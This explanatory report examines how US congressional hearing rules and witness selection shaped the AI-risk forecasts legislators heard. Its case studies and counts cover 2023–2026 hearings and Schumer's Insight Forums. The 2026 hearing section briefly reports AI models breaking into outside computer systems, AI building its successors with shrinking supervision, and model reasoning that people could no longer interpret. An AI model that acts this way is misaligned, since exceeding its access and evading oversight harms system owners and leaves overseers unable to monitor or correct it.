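# How witness selection and hearing formats shaped the airing of disagreement over AI risk

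## What are the rules on who speaks at a hearing, and for how long?

Legislators began to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) regularly in 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had brought it to the general public. Committees of the US Congress and the British Parliament invited researchers, company executives, academics and campaigners to explain how dangerous AI might become, and how soon. Some witnesses warned of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Others thought such outcomes unlikely and worried more about fraud and lost jobs, or about regulation that would hold back a useful technology.

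How much of this disagreement legislators heard depended partly on procedure. Rules and customs, most of them much older than the debate over AI risk, governed who was invited, how long each speaker had, what was put in writing and whether the public could watch. In the United States, the main setting was the committee hearing.

### Hearings and their alternatives

A hearing is a formal session at which a House or Senate committee takes statements from invited witnesses and then questions them. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a 2006 guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, sorts hearings by purpose. Legislative hearings examine a bill or an issue that may lead to one. Oversight hearings review how agencies carry out existing law, and investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing. Most hearings on AI risk were legislative in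 this sense, though many did not consider a particular bill.

In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You studied 74,077 published hearings from 1961 to 2018 and measured how many falsifiable statements about policy the testimony contained. Committees relied more on the kinds of witnesses who make such statements while a policy was still taking shape, and less once they were considering a specific bill. They also stress that hearings are public, so members use them to promote a position as well as to learn. A single hearing can serve both purposes. At a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that he could trace proposals in his legislative framework to comments by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and by others who had testified.

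The committee's chair calls the hearing. In the House, the chair must normally announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, and the hearing must be open to the public and to cameras unless members vote to close it on limited grounds such as national security. A roundtable is a discussion between legislators and guests without these formal rules. In a private briefing, an expert or official informs members or their staff, usually with no public transcript. "Forum" has no fixed procedural meaning. The best-known example in this field is the AI Insight Forums, nine closed Senate meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened between September and December 2023. The rules on calling and questioning witnesses apply to committee hearings, so they don't cover a meeting convened by a party leader.

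### Who may call a witness

Congressional committees have a majority side, from the party that controls the chamber, and a minority side. Witnesses are called majority or minority witnesses depending on which side picked them. In the House rules for the 2025–2026 Congress, clause 2(j)(1) of Rule XI gives minority members the right to call witnesses of their choice on at least one day of a hearing, if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

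The minority's right to call witnesses has been in the House rules since the early 1970s, but it is limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), the chair still sets the day and place, decides whether the minority's witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and may limit testimony to the announced subject. The majority may schedule another day with more of its own witnesses. If a minority witness declines to come, the committee does not have to issue a subpoena, an order that compels attendance. Minorities rarely invoke the clause formally. It works mainly as a "backstop" because both sides know that it exists, and the majority usually agrees to invite some of the minority's choices to the original hearing.

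No House rule fixes the ratio of majority to minority witnesses, so it is set by custom. A common arrangement is a single panel of four, with three majority witnesses and one minority witness. The minority then has to fit everything it wants the committee to hear into one person's testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes some committees' rules under which the minority may treat its right to call witnesses as fulfilled if the chair lets it call at least one.

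The minority's right also assumes that the two sides of an issue are the two parties, but experts on AI risk do not divide neatly by party. The joint committee of Congress that proposed the rule in 1966 wanted a safeguard for cases in which witnesses for the minority position got no time, and it described the normal practice as hearing "both sides of the issue". Under the rule, a Republican chair and a Democratic ranking member (the senior minority member) could each pick a witness who expects powerful AI within five years, or each pick one who does not, and the committee would comply either way.

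The Senate's equivalent, paragraph 4(d) of Senate Rule XXVI, gives the minority much the same right in every committee except Appropriations. Senators seldom invoke it either. The Congressional Research Service's report on arranging witnesses, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), says that members of both parties settle the list informally, and that committees generally try to have a range of views represented but may invite only witnesses with particular views. A few committees go further in their own rules. The Finance Committee, for example, directs its staff to aim for a balance of views early in its hearings and lets every member choose witnesses. British select committees do not have separate party slates of witnesses.

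### One witness, from invitation to printed record

If a House subcommittee wants to hear from a university researcher on the risks of advanced AI, committee staff identify candidates and often interview them. The chair then sends the witness a letter with the purpose, date and place of the hearing, and often a limit on speaking time.

The researcher also files a full written statement for the record. House rules require committees to get one in advance "to the greatest extent practicable", and many committees set a deadline of a day or two before the hearing. The Senate requires filing at least one day ahead, although the chair and the ranking member together can waive this. Committees seldom limit the statement's length. Staff read it before the hearing and draft questions from it, so an argument that the researcher leaves out of the speech can still come up if a staff member notices it.

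A House witness from outside government must submit a curriculum vitae and disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing. The witness must also disclose any fiduciary role, such as director or adviser, in an organization with an interest in that subject. The rules do not require witnesses to disclose payments from private companies, so a researcher whose institute takes money from an AI developer can comply fully without mentioning that money.

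Members usually make opening remarks, and the chair introduces the witnesses. The chair may put them under oath, but most committees rarely do so at legislative hearings; sworn testimony is more common in investigations. The researcher then speaks, generally for about five minutes. The committee or its chair sets this limit, since the House rule requires only that witnesses keep to "brief summaries" of their statements. *Joint Hearing on "Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance"* (Miller, 2024) transcribes a typical case from the Joint Economic Committee, in which Representative David Schweikert told four witnesses, "Everyone gets five minutes". One of them, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made three points aloud and referred the committee to three appendixes in his written testimony.

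Questioning then follows the five-minute rule, set out in clause 2(j)(2) of House Rule XI. Each member has five minutes, including the time witnesses take to answer. Chairs usually alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some follow an "early bird" rule and call on members in order of arrival. A chair may allow further rounds, and a committee may vote to let selected members or staff question a witness for longer.

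The Senate as a whole has no such limit. The Congressional Research Service's report on witness testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), notes that several committees have adopted their own, some of which give each senator five minutes with each witness until everyone present has had a turn.

Neither chamber's rules give witnesses a turn to question one another. Committees often seat witnesses with divergent views on the same panel, and they can order the speakers so that one responds to another's argument. After the opening statements, though, a witness can respond to another only if a member asks for the response or allows it.

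Members may also send written questions, called questions for the record, which the researcher answers after the hearing. Committees usually publish the transcript and may include the written statements and these answers. The Senate requires committees to post a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. House witnesses may correct only technical, grammatical or typographical errors in a transcript, so a researcher who regrets a number given aloud cannot replace it there.

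### The time budget

If four witnesses face fifteen members and everyone keeps to five minutes, the witnesses' opening statements take 20 minutes and the questions take 75. That makes 95 minutes, not counting the members' opening remarks.

Members' questions and comments take up part of the 75 minutes, and the four witnesses share the rest. If members talk for two of their five minutes, the answers take up 45 minutes, or a little over 11 for each witness. With the opening statement, each witness speaks for about 16 minutes. A member who leaves three minutes for answers and wants all four witnesses to address the same question can give each about 45 seconds.

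The House rule's wording permits a much longer hearing. Questioning under the five-minute rule must continue until every member who wishes to do so has had an opportunity to question each witness. In a memo, the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) read this as giving each member five minutes per witness rather than per panel. According to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, an older page on House procedure, committees usually apply the five minutes to the whole panel. For the same four witnesses and fifteen members, the two readings compare as follows.

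| | Five minutes per member for the whole panel | Five minutes per member for each witness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Questioning | 75 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Total | 95 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Questioning time per witness | 18 min 45 s | 75 minutes |
| One member's time with one witness, if shared equally | 1 min 15 s | 5 minutes |

More than five hours of testimony would be hard to fit into a legislative day, which explains the custom well enough. Actual hearings can take less or more time than this calculation suggests. Some members do not come, which leaves time for a second round of questions. Some committees exempt the chair and the ranking member from the limit, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2006 that some did not routinely enforce it.

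### What a forecast contains, and what can happen to it

A forecast of AI risk has an outcome, a date and a probability, as in "a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100." Much of what people say about AI risk lacks at least one of these. People often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI leading to catastrophe, without giving a date or defining catastrophe. Two experts can then seem to contradict each other when they are forecasting different things. For example, one may expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary) by 2035 while another thinks extinction very unlikely this century, and both could be right.

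Witnesses can appear to disagree just because their estimates cover different periods. Suppose an economist thinks that a permanent loss of human control could come only through AGI, and that the chance of it would be 10 percent whenever AGI arrived. She puts the chance of AGI at 10 percent by 2035 and 80 percent by 2100. Her probability that AGI arrives by 2035 and leads to loss of control is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent. For AGI by 2100, it is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8 percent. A committee that heard the first figure from her and the second from another witness might conclude that they disagreed by a factor of eight, even though their beliefs could be identical.

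Now suppose a computer scientist sits beside her on the panel. He is forecasting the same outcome, AGI by 2035 followed by a permanent loss of control, but gives it a 5 percent chance, while she gives it 1 percent. This is a real disagreement, and one of three things can happen to it. The committee has aired it if members hear both figures, even if the next question is about something else.

The committee has reconciled a disagreement between witnesses if somebody finds the reason for the gap or narrows it. For example, a member might ask two witnesses how likely AGI is by 2035, and hear 50 percent from one and 10 percent from the other. The member might then ask how likely loss of control would be if AGI did arrive, and hear 10 percent from both. Without either witness changing their mind, members would learn that the whole gap comes from timing, and could ask what evidence bears on that.

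The committee has ignored the disagreement if one or both forecasts never reach the discussion. This happens if the staff invite only the economist. It also happens if the computer scientist puts his 5 percent forecast late in his written statement and spends his five minutes on export controls, and no member asks about the forecast. His number is then in the printed record, and a member could still ask for his reasons in a question for the record, but the members in the room have heard only one forecast.

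## Who chooses the witnesses, and what does that do to the range of forecasts?

The simplest way for a committee to ignore a forecast is to invite nobody who holds it. The chair makes the final decision on most invitations. Political scientists who studied six decades of congressional hearings found that factors besides expertise affect who is invited, though their data end in 2018, before AI risk became a regular subject in Congress.

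### What changes the mix of witnesses

Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, studied who is invited to testify, using a set of hearings much like the one in *Hearings on the Hill*. They sorted 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by the organization each one came from. Federal officials were the largest group, at about 25 percent. Corporations supplied about 9 percent, and think tanks and universities together a little over 8 percent, according to the full breakdown in their manuscript.

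Ban and colleagues compared House legislative hearings under unified government with those under divided government, when the president's party does not control the House, allowing for differences between committees, issues and presidents. Under divided government, federal officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of roughly 35 percent at these hearings. Think tanks and universities gained 2 points, about a fifth of their usual share, and witnesses from inside Congress gained about 1. The drop in officials came on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses. Ban and colleagues conclude that majorities want federal officials' knowledge but are wary of giving the other party's president a platform.

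These shifts are real but small. On panels of four, a shift of 2 percentage points means about one more researcher in every twelve or thirteen hearings.

The shift away from analytical witnesses once there is a bill also appears in who is invited. Unions, trade associations and membership groups made up a larger share of witnesses, and officials, researchers and corporations a smaller one. Committees also called more witnesses, from a wider mix of organizations. The paper's explanation is that a chair who has not yet taken a position has more to gain from learning, while a committee with a bill to defend wants to find out who will support it and get that support on the record.

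This way of sorting hearings has a weakness when applied to AI. None of the four hearings compared below considered a specific bill, so all four would count as exploratory. But the chairs of three had already taken a position. One chair's committee had voted for a ban on state AI laws a week before the hearing, and the other two chairs were about to introduce their own bills.

From 1972 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for congressional committees and helped them sort through competing expert opinions. The new Republican majority in the House ended the office's funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the change in witness lists at the two House committees that had relied on it most, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, with the change elsewhere. Researchers had made up 7.3 percent of witnesses before the cut, and their share fell by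 at least 24 percent.

The comparison is limited evidence because it covers only two committees, and the House cut committee staff in the same year. Still, it runs against the natural expectation that committees would replace lost in-house advice with more outside experts. It is directly relevant to AI because Energy and Commerce held one of the hearings discussed below. OTA staff used to do much of the work of reconciling forecasts, such as finding out why two experts disagreed before either testified.

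### What the data cannot say about experts

Ban and colleagues recorded where witnesses worked because expertise and ideology are hard to measure for so many people. As in *Hearings on the Hill*, they also looked at how analytical the testimony was. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they calculated the share of each witness's words that came from a list of words that tend to signal analysis. Federal officials and people from think tanks and research organizations scored highest, and private citizens and religious representatives scored lowest. The gap between federal officials and private citizens was 1.7 words per hundred, or about 32 words in testimony of average length.

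That measures vocabulary, so a witness who made a careless forecast in analytical language would score as well as one who made a careful forecast. The data do not include what witnesses predicted, whether their predictions came true, or whether they specialized in the hearing's subject. So they cannot show whether committees invite good experts, or whether the quality of experts falls when the majority changes.

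Grouping witnesses by type of affiliation also hides disagreement. The free-market R Street Institute and the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the technology industry, would probably both count as think tanks, but their witnesses took opposite sides at the same hearing in May 2025.

Ban and colleagues measure the variety of a panel by squaring each witness type's share, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. If two of three witnesses come from universities and one from a company, the score is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)², or 0.44. A panel drawn from a single type scores 0, and the highest possible score for four witnesses is 0.75. The table applies the formula to four AI hearings, with every research group counted as a think tank.

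| Hearing | Chair; ranking member | Witnesses | Variety of affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | Richard Blumenthal (Democrat); Josh Hawley (Republican) | Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 0.44 |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, 21 May 2025 | Gus Bilirakis (Republican); Jan Schakowsky (Democrat) | Sean Heather, US Chamber of Commerce; Amba Kak, AI Now Institute; Adam Thierer, R Street Institute; Marc Bhargava, General Catalyst | 0.63 |
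| Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May 2025 | Ted Cruz (Republican); Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Lisa Su, AMD; Michael Intrator, CoreWeave; Brad Smith, Microsoft | 0 |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | Josh Hawley (Republican); Andy Kim (Democrat) | Chris Painter, METR; Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research; Paul Ohm, Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette, Dragos; Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 0.32 |

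Nobody on the highest-scoring panel forecast a catastrophe. The July 2023 panel scored second highest, and all three of its members thought the danger was serious.

### A panel that both leaders wanted

Blumenthal and Hawley ran their 2023 hearings on AI jointly, and that September they published a shared legislative framework that included licensing. Each of the main panels had three witnesses. In May they heard Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. In July they heard two academics, Russell and Bengio, and one company head, Amodei. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official listing, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), does not mark any of the July witnesses as a majority or minority choice.

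In an ordinary hearing, the minority uses its seat to call a witness who will contest the majority's case. Here the leaders of both sides already wanted regulation, so they had little to bargain over when choosing witnesses. The hearing was subtitled "Principles for Regulation", and its question was what the rules should contain. Neither senator had an obvious reason to give a third of the panel to someone who doubted that rules were needed. This is an inference from their positions, since committees do not have to explain their invitations.

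The witnesses' views were already public, since all three had signed a one-sentence statement eight weeks earlier that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

If experts were evenly divided between the worried and the unworried, three picked at random would all be worried one time in eight. A panel of three worried experts therefore suggests that the selection favored them or that most experts were worried. Small panels can also miss minority views by chance. A view held by one expert in five would be missing from 51 percent of random panels of three and 33 percent of random panels of five.

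At the July 2023 Senate hearing, witnesses presented forecasts of catastrophic risk and none opposed them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was an available opponent of similar standing. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and had publicly dismissed fears that AI would take over. Without a witness who shared his view, senators could ask about the reasons for it only from people who disagreed with him.

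### Three witnesses and one

The House hearing of 21 May 2025 had the common arrangement of three witnesses for the majority and one for the minority. The R Street Institute's online preview, *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, describes one of the four, Kak, as a witness for Democrats who defended state laws.

A week earlier, Republicans on Energy and Commerce had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Their memo for the hearing listed three questions: how much a patchwork of state laws was undermining American competitiveness, how the European Union's AI Act served as a cautionary tale, and what the United States would risk if China pulled ahead. All three are about the drawbacks of regulation, and a witness could answer them fully without estimating any harm from AI.

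The committee did air a disagreement over the moratorium. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had led the House's AI task force, noted that Kak opposed it, Thierer strongly supported it, and Bhargava supported it with caveats. He asked Heather, who said the Chamber would support it. The three majority witnesses did not fully agree, however. Bhargava, an investor, told Representative Laurel Lee that the government should require AI developers to publish basic documentation about their models, as long as the requirements were minimal.

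No witness or member said that AI might cause mass deaths or escape human control, according to the official transcript of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Kak described harms that had already happened, citing a 14-year-old who killed himself after involvement with a chatbot, a system that cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and another that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of benefit fraud. When a member brought up AI's promise to cure cancer, she doubted the industry's claims about superintelligence and said that "the receipts don't exist yet".

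The forecasts members heard were economic. Heather cited an estimate that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and Bhargava said that AI might create $15 to $20 trillion over the next few decades. Heather came closest to discussing dangerous AI when he argued against European disclosure rules, warning that publishing technical know-how could enable the misuse of powerful systems.

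Catastrophic risk was relevant to the hearing's topic, state and European regulation, because one of the state measures discussed addressed it. Thierer praised Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing "a major AI regulatory effort" in California the year before. That bill, SB 1047, would have required the developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass-casualty harms. The members heard that a governor had rejected it, but nobody on the panel explained the forecast behind the bill.

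The single minority seat helps explain why. Democrats had one witness to oppose the moratorium, and they chose one who could describe people already harmed. A second minority witness might have raised longer-term dangers.

Members then mostly questioned the witnesses their own party had chosen. Nineteen members asked questions or used their time to speak. Seven of the eight Democrats questioned only Kak. Cliff Bentz was the only one of the eleven Republicans to ask her anything, and his question was to the whole panel. The main exception was Lori Trahan, a Democrat who questioned Bhargava about Europe. Most members therefore spent their time with a witness who already agreed with them.

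Different committees can also call the same witness. In an account published by the R Street Institute, Thierer describes testifying at three House hearings on AI between 8 April and 5 June 2025, each before a different committee. The hearings covered competition with China, regulation, and the government's own use of AI. Counting that spring's hearings therefore overstates how many separate views members heard.

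### Four companies from one supply chain

Two weeks before the House hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee held "Winning the AI Race". The committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), gives the aim as finding ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". All four witnesses were executives at companies in that chain. OpenAI builds models, AMD designs chips, CoreWeave rents out computing power, and Microsoft sells cloud services and software. The companies were also one another's partners and customers, and Microsoft's Smith told the senators that each company's success depended on the others.

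Unsurprisingly, then, the four witnesses agreed on the main point. PBS reported that they unanimously urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects. They differed when Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said it could help but was not needed.

Cantwell, who led the minority, differed with Cruz over tariffs and standards, but both wanted American companies to move faster. She was proud to see two of the witnesses there on behalf of the Pacific Northwest, and the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* quotes her as saying "Let's allow these people to do what they do best". As with the panel that Blumenthal and Hawley put together in 2023, the leaders of both parties and the witnesses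 shared a goal, though in 2023 it was to restrain AI companies and in 2025 it was to help them.

None of the four opening statements forecast catastrophe. The subject came up as a joke in the first round of questions (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, said he would sleep better about Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, knowing that these four were behind the wheel. He then asked what they needed from government in five words or less, and Smith's answer began with "more electricians".

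The hearing could have aired a disagreement about where AI is heading. Smith said in his opening statement that the industry was "emphatically" trying to help people become better, not to build machines better than people. OpenAI's stated mission concerns AGI, which Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, defined as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". These two aims are at least in tension. If the panel had included a critic, someone would probably have said so.

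The hearing also shows that the witness list alone doesn't explain the forecasts. Altman had been the leading witness in May 2023 too, at a hearing with a different title, and his forecasts were different. That year he called for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. Lima-Strong reports that in 2025 he said requiring companies to get systems vetted before release would be "disastrous". The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused him of acting as if AI carried no major downside risk, and quoted another commentator, Peter Wildeford, who recalled Altman's earlier warning that the technology could "go quite wrong". Fortune (2025) noted the same reversal but added that the whole hearing was about competition with China. Altman may have changed his mind, or his view of what Washington wanted to hear, or he may just have answered the questions put to him.

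### Rogue agents and a missing chief executive

Republicans still controlled the Senate in September 2026, under the same president, but Hawley, now chairing a Homeland Security subcommittee, assembled a very different panel from Cruz's. A study that compares periods of unified and divided government cannot detect such a difference between two chairs of the same party.

The hearing came after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. Painter is from METR and Hobbhahn is from Apollo Research, organizations that test advanced models for dangerous behavior. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a group that forecasts AI development. Ohm teaches law, and Gaudette works for a company that protects industrial control systems. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists no witness from a company that develops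 frontier models.

Members heard specific forecasts about loss of control. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hobbhahn said that the leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and that AI capabilities were improving faster than the tools to control them. He called the recent incidents "warning shots". Kokotajlo described companies putting AI systems in charge of making the systems that would make their successors, with less and less direct human supervision. Hobbhahn's forecast included an outcome and a time frame, though "could" leaves the probability open. Neither hearing in May 2025 produced a forecast that specific on this subject.

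Nobody on the panel argued that such an outcome was unlikely. Gaudette gave the most restrained account of the threat, saying that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In one attack on a Mexican water utility, AI helped an intruder try thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. This puts today's attacks in perspective but does not address Hobbhahn's claim about automated researchers, so the most alarming forecasts went unopposed, as they had in July 2023.

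Altman, whose company's agents were at the center of the discussion, may have been the person best placed to oppose them. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

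If a person declines an invitation to testify, the committee can issue a subpoena, although Ban and colleagues note that people who receive invitations are often eager to testify. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks a charge of contempt, but a subpoena cannot force a witness to give a candid forecast. Hawley's five witnesses testified under oath, so they could be punished for knowingly false statements but not for honest predictions that turned out to be wrong. A chief executive under subpoena could also say, perhaps truthfully, that he has no number to give.

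Altman appeared in May 2025, when the chair's announced purpose was to remove restraints on companies like his, but not in September 2026. Two hearings are too few to show that he picks friendly ones, and five days was short notice for the second. Whatever his reason, members heard OpenAI's view of the risk in private meetings, where no other witness could hear it, and the public hearing went ahead without it.

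### How senators divided over slowing AI

Since no witness made the case for pressing ahead, senators made it themselves. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said China would not pause if the United States did. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, stressed the need to stay competitive with China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country behind if China did not accept similar limits.

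Support for binding rules also crossed party lines. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for reckless design. Blumenthal, his partner from 2023, promoted their bill to set up federal testing of advanced AI, with loss of control among the incidents to be assessed. Kim, the ranking member, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, a day after AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". None of these three proposals amounts to a pause, and a senator could consistently support all of them while agreeing with Ernst about China.

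The sharpest disagreement was over what the Chinese government would do. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why a state that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run free in its economy. If he was right, China had its own reasons to limit such systems, and American restraint would carry less risk than Ernst and Peters feared. The panel included people who test models, a law professor, a forecaster and a security executive, but no specialist on Chinese policy who could have told the senators which assumption was better founded. Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, and said that researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model's reasoning the year before.

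## Did industry dominate the witness lists?

Industry dominated two well-known events. Technology chief executives took more than half the seats at the first AI Insight Forum in September 2023, and company executives took all four seats at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 8 May 2025. Over a longer run of hearings and forums in 2023 and 2024, people who worked for technology companies at the time made up about four in ten of those invited. Industry had a majority only if the count includes academics with company ties and people who had left the industry, some of whom came to criticize it.

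### Twenty-one witnesses, counted several ways

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recorded testimony. She made a table of each witness's affiliation and the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or the media. She then looked for recurring themes in the testimony by marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them by the view of AI they expressed.

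Leach describes the participants as "overwhelmingly" representing the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen as its representatives. Her table, however, lists 21 names. It labels ten of the 17 witnesses in the first five hearings as technology industry, which matches her ten but leaves the sixteen unexplained. Recounting the table gives these results.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses added | Total | Share of 21 |
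|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff of technology companies | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman, Gupta | 8 | 38% |
| Also academics with company ties | Marcus, Bengio | 10 | 48% |
| Also people with a past role at a company | Toner, Mitchell, Saunders | 13 | 62% |
| Also a past role missing from the table | Harris | 14 | 67% |

Leach's share of ten in sixteen, or 63 percent, therefore holds only under the wider definitions of industry, which put Altman in the same group as critics of the companies. Helen Toner, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to remove Altman in 2023, and William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI's technical staff. They appeared with Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris at the sixth hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", because they knew the companies from inside and were willing to fault them.

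The narrow definition has problems too. Mitchell had left Google but was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so she could fairly be counted in the first row, raising its total to nine. Three of the eight already in that row (Ahmed, Colman and Gupta) ran small companies that sell tools for making or detecting synthetic media, and their interests differ from OpenAI's. Three other witnesses, at a hearing on journalism, spoke for publishers and broadcasters, which are businesses but not the kind critics have in mind. If "industry" meant any company or trade association, the count would be 11.

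### The Insight Forums and the panels of 2025

Schumer invited 22 people to his first forum. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023) counted 13 of them (59 percent) as technology chief executives. That count included Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had stopped running Microsoft and Google years earlier. The article listed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the researchers and advocates. Depending on how these three are classified, the count ranges from 11 to 14.

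Later forums were more mixed. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* for the website Tech Policy Press, counted 108 guests over the first six forums, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Industry's share was 41 percent, close to the narrow count for the Judiciary hearings. If the 13 chief executives are among those 44, industry had at most 31 of the 86 seats at the second to sixth forums, or 36 percent. Civil society is a broad label here, covering unions and civil rights groups as well as the conservative Heritage Foundation.

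Unions had 13 of the 127 seats at the first seven forums. Eight of those were at the meetings on the workforce and on copyright, where it would have been hard to leave unions out. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a guest at the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first, "perhaps the most visible", and glad that the later ones were more diverse.

At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, six of the 17 guests worked for AI companies or invested in them. The ninth and final forum, on national security, tilted back toward industry. Going by the affiliations on Miller's list, 11 of its 21 guests worked for technology or defense companies, investors, consultancies or their trade association. The only counterweights were the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center for Justice and one union. Many of the technology guests asked the government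 to "make big bets on AI", and Matthew Biggs, the union president, replied that billions of dollars of public money needed strict oversight. Attendees told Miller that the group spent little time on whether the military should buy more AI at all.

The 2025 panels leaned further toward industry, at least among the hearings that drew the most attention. The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened its series on 9 April with four witnesses (Iyer, 2025): Schmidt, now chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy nonprofit; Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron; Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies training data; and David Turk, a former energy official now at Columbia University. In *Opening Statement*, the committee's chairman, Guthrie (2025), told Schmidt that the idea for the hearing came from Schmidt's book talk at the Library of Congress, which Guthrie had left thinking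 "we needed to have the entire Congress hear your presentation".

The first of the two May hearings described above had four company executives as witnesses. The second had one investor, one trade association representative and two think tank representatives. For the 25 June hearing, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) lists one company witness, Anthropic's Clark, beside Thomas Mahnken of a defense think tank and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Across these three panels and the one that included Schmidt, eight of the 15 witnesses (53 percent) worked for or invested in AI companies. The count rises to nine with the US Chamber of Commerce's witness and to ten with Schmidt, who used to work at Google. Congress held many other AI hearings that year, so these figures describe only a few prominent panels.

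### The complaint that companies set the terms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the few people at the first forum who did not come from a company. Beforehand, she complained on X of "a severe underrepresentation of civil society, academia and advocacy groups" and suspected that officials wrongly thought those groups knew less about the technology. Afterwards, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023), she said that chief executives had exaggerated what AI could do and that the meeting was closer to a rally than a working policy discussion.

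The complaint centers on her suspicion about officials. Legislators who believe that only builders understand AI will invite builders and trust them even on questions where they have no special knowledge, such as who should be liable for harm. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the belief a myth. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute said that executives like Schmidt encouraged the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress, which she called "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry. In the same remarks, which the AI Now Institute republished, she traced the friendly reception Altman got at his hearing to private occasions that witness lists don't record, such as a dinner with lawmakers.

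Leach tried to show the effect in the transcripts. She found three ideas that company witnesses voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. She argues that senators dropped the witnesses' qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Blumenthal cited curing cancer and helping to stop climate change as examples of "enormously productive uses", without the "one day".

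That example is fair, but others are weaker. Leach also quotes Senator Dick Durbin, but he kept the hedges, saying "I've heard of the potential" and that companies "could" use AI to find drugs. She pairs William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", with Senator Cory Booker, who said there was no way to put the genie back. Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from Dally, and both may have been using a cliché.

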